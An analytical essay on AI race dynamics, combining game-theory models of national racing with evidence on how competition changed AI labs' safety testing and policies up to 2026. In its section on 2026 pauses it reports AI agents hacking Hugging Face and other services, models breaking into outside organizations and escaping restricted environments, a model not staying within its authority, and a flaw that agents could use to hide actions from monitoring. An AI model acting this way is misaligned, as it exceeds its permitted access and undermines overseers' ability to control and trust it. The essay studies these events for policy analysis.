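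Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ascribe to supporters of racing, mentioned earlier, have this structure (higher is better, and one's own payoff comes first):

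| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Own side races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives a side 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 each, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes a mutual race worse for both countries, but a country whose rival races still does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. They also doubt that the winner would dominate the world, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. With that change, a country whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing.

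They conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy", but this is true only in the strict sense. Racing is now as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the risk of war.

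| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Holding back is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never |
| **A race is more dangerous** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never |
| **Winning is also worth less** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never |
| **Restraint is also worth more** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | the rival is over 33% likely to hold back |

The last row is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and if one doubts the other, he will chase a hare instead. The 33% threshold depends on the exact payoffs, but every trust dilemma has one.

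Even in the last row, racing is the best response to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race. They add in a footnote that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set this possibility aside. It deserves more attention, because if a second racer made extinction much more likely, a country might do better to hold back even if its rival was already racing.

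Katzke and Futerman think that even the winner of a race would be in grave danger. They also describe a trust dilemma in which a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do so.

But a country whose rival had stopped could build superintelligence carefully and still come first. If haste is the main danger, that country has a reason to cheat even if it trusts its rival to stop. The trust dilemma therefore holds only if superintelligence is too dangerous to build even slowly, or if the rival could detect the cheating and respond.

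### Which belief about catastrophe changes the game?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

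Accelerating against a country that holds back raises one's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In that case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the left side is smaller, the race is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than coming second, so the expected gain is 24. If c is 10, each country does best by racing whatever the other does, but if c is 40, each does best by holding back as long as it expects the other to.

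In this model, racing is always the best response to a rival who races, because the rival has already created the danger and a second racer adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues admit that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. They probably would be, because two hurried projects give AI two chances to escape and each project pushes the other to go faster.

The game can be worked through with explicit probabilities. Suppose a rival's victory is half as good as one's own (v = 0.5). Each side has a 50% chance of coming first if both race or both hold back, and an 80% chance if it races alone. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both hold back, and the risk in the other cases varies by row.

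| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.42 | Trust dilemma |
| 10% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.54 | Chicken |
| 30% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.42 | Holding back is always better |

(For example, a country that races alone at a 10% risk gets 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.81.)

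A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when a side believes that racing against a rival that has stopped is dangerous enough. With these numbers, the threshold is a risk of about 21%. It is 41% for someone who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as extinction, and 11% for someone who sets v at 0.8.

If one side is racing, whether the other should race too depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Here, racing stops being the best reply once a second racer cuts the chance of survival by more than a fifth. The result in the third row is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other doesn't. Chicken is also dangerous, because each side may try to convince the other that it will never back down.

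The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. If Washington thinks a lone racer faces a 30% risk and Beijing thinks the risk is 10%, Washington may be willing to hold back in return for Chinese restraint, while Beijing will race either way. Mutual restraint is therefore not stable unless Chinese leaders share the American fear of superintelligence.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) still models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that governments value relative capability over absolute safety, because an opponent's superiority threatens them immediately and misalignment threatens them only later. On that assumption, competition pushes alignment work down to the minimum. That may describe some governments accurately, but a frightening enough accident could change what they value.

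### Why would going faster be more dangerous?

In all these games, speed adds risk by assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is how powerful its best AI is, and its safety range is how powerful an AI it can handle safely. Safety research extends the safety range, and tests show how close the frontier is to the limit of that range. If the frontier is about to pass the limit, the developer has to stop.

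Much safety research consists of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, hidden goals or signs of deception. Racing makes these tests less useful, because finding a problem does little good if the developer feels it must keep racing anyway.

Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI. If developers normally spend eight months at a given level of capability and a race cuts this to four, safety researchers have half as long to study models at that level before more powerful ones replace them. Laws and international agreements take time as well, and language models can't quickly make a parliament trust a foreign government.

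If safety research needs frontier models, slowing AI development also slows safety research. That is a good argument against pausing too early, but it is also a reason to pause later, as Bostrom recommends. Suppose a month of safety research on today's models yields one unit of progress, and a month on models just short of superintelligence yields five. A six-month pause now would yield six units, and the same pause later would yield 30. The more safety research depends on powerful models, the more valuable it is to spend time with them before building the next ones. A race makes it hardest to take that time when models are close to superintelligence, which is when it would help most.

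A pause wouldn't remove the danger immediately, either. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that if existing AI is already more capable than developers can handle safely, it keeps creating risk until safety research catches up.

### How much caution do competitors give up?

A choice between racing and holding back leaves out how careful each racer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

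A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". This last value is the v used earlier. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is, and let μ be 1. Suppose one team lowers its safety by one percentage point. This raises its chance of winning by about one point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since both teams' AIs are equally safe. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster, which costs it half a point. It will keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost:

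s × e = ½, so s = 1/(2e)

If enmity is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.8, the chance is 37.5%. If enmity is 0.5 or less, neither team cuts corners on safety.

The earlier worked example held the risks fixed, so a low v made racing more attractive, but here the risks depend on v. If each side believes that the other's victory would be as bad as extinction, this fear makes both reckless, and extinction becomes likely. Each side then expects a payoff of 0.25, whereas it would expect 0.5 if both were fully careful.

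Armstrong and colleagues also calculate what happens with more teams and more information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Knowing how the teams compare also makes the race more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will neglect safety to stay ahead.

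But more teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks. At μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, have a more favourable view of information. Countries that learn about their rivals' capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety to win if they are close. In their model, a race is usually safer when countries know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory, and supporters of racing to AGI think we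 are in that kind of race.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always builds the AI and that nobody can wait for it to become safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when countries will deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They find that a lagging country won't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the two countries are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. This offers little reassurance about the United States and China, since they may be bitter rivals and the laggard is very capable.

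*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region", where competitors deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. This can be rational if waiting is worse. Suppose deploying now has an expected value of −10, but waiting lets a rival deploy first, which is worth −15. Each competitor would deploy, though both would prefer that nobody did.

### Does it help if the race lasts for years?

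Countries can watch each other for years and change course, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. In this version, both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

In the earlier case, a side that accelerates alone gains 24 and loses 10. In a single round, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, ignoring profits from ordinary AI in the meantime, a side that cheats keeps its advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Its expected gain is 24 times the probability of that, while its expected loss is still 10. So cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 42% likely to arrive before the rival notices and speeds up. That probability might be far below 42% if the rival can detect cheating within a few months, but a sudden intelligence explosion could push it above 42%.

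Fudenberg and Koh reach similar conclusions about two companies that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger rises as the more advanced company gets further ahead of that research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. The companies can settle into racing if the danger is low, into either racing or pacing (keeping in step with safety research) if it is intermediate, and only into pacing if it is high.

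Pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does, gives up some growth. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed, but safety research moves half as fast, so pacing allows growth of only 10%. The companies are better off pacing together only if the risk of disaster from racing is more than about 10% a year. This assumes they care only about the profits they would lose in a disaster. The threshold would be lower if they also cared about the people who died.

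Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company with a hidden model can build a large lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information adds danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Those teams can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to catch a cheat and respond.

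### What happens when people play these games?

People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Soon after inventing the game, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, play it 100 times for small sums. Both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds, although in theory they should have defected in every one.

A trust dilemma is harder to resolve with more players. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and the group's lowest number largely determined everyone's payoff. Everyone did best if they all chose 7, but choosing 1 was safe. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number soon fell to 1, while most pairs that stayed together reached 7. This suggests that two governments may find it easier to avoid a race than a dozen companies would,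 although the players in the experiment were risking only small sums of money.

War games are closer to the subject, though they are less controlled. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision is some evidence of how such people behave under pressure, but the higher odds reflect only the moderator's view of how China would respond.

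Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which examined a war game about a race to build radically transformative AI. Players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This supports the fear that a losing country might attack, although people may be more willing to start a war in a game, where nobody can die.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises. A simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing an acute crisis for American security that is also a sign of a transformative AI future. Such exercises can help Washington prepare, but they are designed to explore American decisions, so they can't show whether Beijing would return a concession.

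### Could an agreement change the game?

In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply, so countries need only enough confidence in each other. Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections could provide that confidence without changing any payoffs. The inspections wouldn't have to be perfect, since the two trust dilemmas above required only 11% and 33% confidence.

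In a prisoner's dilemma, a country is tempted to race even with proof that its rival has stopped, so an agreement also has to penalise cheating. In the supporters' table, racing alone scores one point more than mutual restraint, so a penalty of more than one point would deter a country from breaking an agreement its rival was honouring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions, but say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to stop a country that expects to dominate the world.

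In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a reward instead. The leading country shares some of its technical discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each keeps the bargain out of self-interest. But Stafford and Trager find that when the benefits of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that cooperation may become possible once a model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

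Successful arms control is rare, even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute this to a problem with inspections. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but if they see too much, they may learn secrets that make the inspected country easier to attack. The problem is worst for widespread technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

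Ordinary AI fits that description. Katzke and Futerman hope that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because satellites can see the enormous data centres it would need, and countries could keep it separate from the computers that run their armed forces. Satellites can't show what the chips are training, but whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips might. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

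Inspections could also make the end of a race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption* finds that they slow the race while countries are developing AGI but create instability when one of them is about to build it. An inspector's report that a rival is nearly finished might persuade a government to attack.

### What if each side could sabotage the other?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to deter racing without an agreement. Any country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing its data centres if necessary. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

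The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. In the supporters' table, a successful lone racer gets 4. If sabotage would reduce that to 0, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint when the chance of sabotage is above 25%. The threat could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if neither side trusts the other's promises.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would last. Developers are likely to improve their security, perhaps using AI to find and fix flaws in their software. Even today, they note, cyberattacks rarely do severe damage to a chosen target. If covert methods stopped working, only missiles would be left. Sabotage can destroy a data centre but not the knowledge of how to train AI with less computing power, so in time a country might not need a large data centre.

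The threat also works only if everyone understands it. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence might not realize that its rival sees an ordinary data centre as a reason for war. A government that does expect it might bomb the wrong building because it thinks its rival's most advanced model is inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that either mistake could lead to nuclear escalation. They also mention a subtler danger, that countries would train AI to police and outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that makes AI hard to control.

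They don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause one. Deterrence might allow time for negotiations, but it might also create so much hostility that they fail. Inspections would make deterrence less dangerous, because a government that was suspicious of a data centre could have it inspected before deciding whether to attack it.

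## How has competition changed what AI developers do?

Mathematical models of a race assume that competitors give up caution to win. AI companies have been competing for more than a decade, and their emails, safety policies and release dates offer some evidence of whether they give up caution in practice. Nearly all of this evidence concerns American companies competing with each other.

### Why did the leading laboratories start?

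On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's blog. A month after that email, Altman offered the project a building in Mountain View. Nine years later, a congressional commission also proposed a Manhattan Project, but to beat China rather than Google.

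Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a later email to Musk, quoted by Futurism, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, explained why he didn't want Musk to be able to become a dictator. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he too worried Hassabis might create one.

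OpenAI's founders at first feared that the wrong people would control AGI, the same fear that drives the race between countries. They also worried about losing control of it. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and in November 2015 he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Competition affected OpenAI before it had built anything. On the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A few weeks later, somebody warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but said that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly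 because it helped OpenAI recruit scientists, for whom it was competing with DeepMind.

Anthropic started in much the same way. Transformer reports that its founders were researchers who left OpenAI because they were alarmed by the pace of progress there. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its position as a calculated bet. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Altman made the same argument in 2015, but for Anthropic the competitors include OpenAI.

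Altman thought that warnings about AI had recruited the people who built it. He wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a laboratory called Safe Superintelligence.

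These examples are all founders of AI companies, so they leave out everyone who heard the warnings and decided not to build AI. Google would also have kept going without any of these companies. But Altman's first email shows how a warning about AI can become a reason to start an AI company. Someone who believes AI is dangerous has a reason to stay away from it, but also has a reason to join in if they believe nobody can stop it. Each new laboratory then makes AI look more inevitable to the next founder.

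### Did competition shorten safety testing?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to evaluate new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said the testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

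A week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2023, because automated tests can run thousands of times overnight. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised safety framework, released days after these reports, relied on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which a human tester might discover after months of testing.

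Competition may also have shortened the safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. If OpenAI chose that date to upstage Google, competition caused the rush. But companies without a rival also set launch dates and hate to miss them, so the tests could have been rushed anyway.

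There is one clear statement that a Chinese competitor hurried an American one. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said in December that it would come out around the end of January, so at least that release seems to have kept to its original schedule.

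Companies also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A model card describes how a model works and how its developer tested it. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

A late test report is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than a short test, because a company can do all its testing on time and be slow to write it up. It may also hold back a report because the contents are embarrassing or because they would help rivals, and only the concern about rivals has much to do with competition.

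The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, comes closest to measuring the trend. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies between those years, so some of the fall may come from stricter scoring. The index also doesn't measure how much competition each company faced.

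### What did companies change in their safety policies?

A written policy is better evidence than a release date because the company often explains its reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that commits it to safeguards for dangerous models. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

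Critics attacked that line, as Fortune (2025) reported. They also objected that OpenAI would no longer have to test whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI would defend the competitor clause by arguing that safeguards do less good once the same danger exists elsewhere. If a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, refusing to sell a similar one protects hardly anybody.

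Loosening safeguards because a rival has weaker ones makes sense for one decision. It works less well as a rule that several companies follow, because each can treat the risk its rivals have already created as the starting point. Suppose companies consider a 5% increase in overall risk too small to be meaningful, and they respond to one another with ten adjustments that each raise the risk by 5%. The risk ends up 63% higher, although no company made a change it considered significant. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to would slow the decline in safeguards, but the least careful developer would still set the standard for everyone else.

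Anthropic had included a similar exception in its policy in October 2024. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went further than the exception and dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

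Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic thus cited competition as its reason for weakening a promise, but it may have had other reasons that it would have been less keen to give. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which made it riskier to include an ambitious promise in one. Anthropic was also growing very fast, so a pause would have cost it more than in 2023, with or without rivals.

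Kaplan's reasoning has some force. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI didn't, the frontier would advance almost as quickly, and Anthropic would have less influence over how. But if every company adopted the new rule, two laboratories a month apart could both continue, however dangerous their models became, because neither would have a significant lead. The rule would therefore rarely apply in a close race, which is when Aschenbrenner and others think caution matters most.

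The rule also suggests that Anthropic had OpenAI and Google in mind rather than Chinese developers. Chinese models were around seven months behind the American frontier, so a short pause would not have let them overtake Anthropic, while OpenAI and Google could have done so in weeks.

### Why did companies stop in 2026?

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, companies started pausing anyway.

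| What stopped | What triggered it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** some training of models meant for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| **OpenAI:** its largest planned training run | The attack, and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Until August 28 |
| **Anthropic:** its riskier training environments | Claude models' break-ins at three outside organizations | Several weeks |
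| **OpenAI:** training of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorized internet access on September 20 | At most 11 days, until October 1 |
| **OpenAI:** the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authority | No fixed term |

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first acted immediately to stop its frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) also tied the suspension to the attack, in which OpenAI's models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

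OpenAI said that the new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their answers. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Competition may have discouraged it from using more computing power for monitoring, but it could also have misjudged which runs were dangerous. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

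OpenAI slowed development of Astra for a different reason. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had crossed its highest threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. No law required this, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The same framework that lets OpenAI follow a careless rival also made it delay its own flagship. Voluntary policies can constrain companies, at least for a while, which is a reason to be concerned when companies weaken them.

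The delay was short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks later. It said it had restarted its largest training run on August 28 after meeting the new security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

In September OpenAI had to pause training of its most capable models again, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, without internet access for the models. It disclosed the restart on October 23.

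The day before that disclosure, two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

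These pauses count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, since OpenAI gave up time and computing power while its rivals kept working. But they are only a mild test of that claim. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, so China could not have caught up, and OpenAI could reason that better security would save time later. A company with no competitors would almost certainly have stopped after such an attack too. Competition might have affected the length of the pauses, but we can't tell how long OpenAI would have waited without competitors.

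Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive because it meant giving up a planned product. Safety and profit favored the same decision to some extent, since a business that gives an AI agent access to its computers doesn't want it to exceed its instructions. It would be harder to shelve a model that customers loved and only its developers feared.

### Can companies compete to be careful?

Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid looking worse. In one example, on September 12, 2026, he promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman promised to match him. Noahpinion reported that Musk and Hassabis also quickly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

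The companies have since kept the promise to different degrees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements don't provide the access Altman promised. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 29, a looser commitment that six companies had signed.

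OpenAI had meanwhile fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the firings, whatever the reason for them, made evaluation harder just as OpenAI was promising more of it.

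Anthropic's choices have also raised doubts. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

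AI companies choose their evaluators, so competition among evaluators could make them lenient, even if competition among AI companies made every company promise more evaluation. There is good evidence for this worry from vehicle emissions testing, where drivers choose the garage. In 2013 Victor Bennett and three colleagues published a study of 28 million emissions tests in New York. Garages that faced more local competition passed more cars, and garages lost customers when they were strict.

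Even a strict evaluator might miss problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are good evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. Companies can therefore compete to be seen with evaluators without becoming much safer. A race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can observe, and outsiders can see a contract with METR more easily than they can tell whether a model is trustworthy.

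The companies also compete for staff, which may encourage caution more than competing for customers does. A laboratory's most valuable researchers can move to a rival within days. Amodei's essay linked its central phrase to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees, and appeared three days after Jacob Coxon announced his protest resignation from Anthropic in a post viewed 170 million times. A reputation for caution has been a recruiting advantage from the beginning. In 2015 OpenAI's recruits joked that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

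It is hard to say how much difference the employees made. Amodei gave other reasons for his essay, including the Hugging Face attack and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help, and he already held most of the views in it. But a chief executive who thinks his researchers might leave has a reason to act whether or not his competitors do.

### Which rival do companies talk about in Washington?

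OpenAI's founders privately worried about Google, but when AI companies talk to the government, they usually mention China. "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces this habit. Lu summarizes much of the paper in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing, called after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including a request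 for looser copyright rules. In 2015, the year they co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman had assured Elon Musk that they would "aggressively support all regulation".

Altman had also made the argument to American intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the argument was "just being used as a sales pitch".

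It is suspicious how easily the Chinese threat supports whatever a company already wants, though some lobbyists surely believe what they say. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, argues that the United States must deny China advanced chips to win. Nvidia wants to sell China those chips and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies could be sincere, but they can't both be right about the policy. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the industry's power, adds that the idea of an arms race wins American firms support from their own government and perhaps from other countries trying to keep up.

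Companies have also cited foreign rivals to justify loosening their own rules. The best example is from February 2025, when Google dropped a 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons. It wrote of a "global competition" in which "democracies should lead", a passage quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Google also had defence contracts to win, which would have been reason enough to drop the promise even without competition from China.

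It is harder to show that the lobbying worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it covered large models regardless of how people used them. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order. But R1 can't have persuaded Trump to do so, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier.

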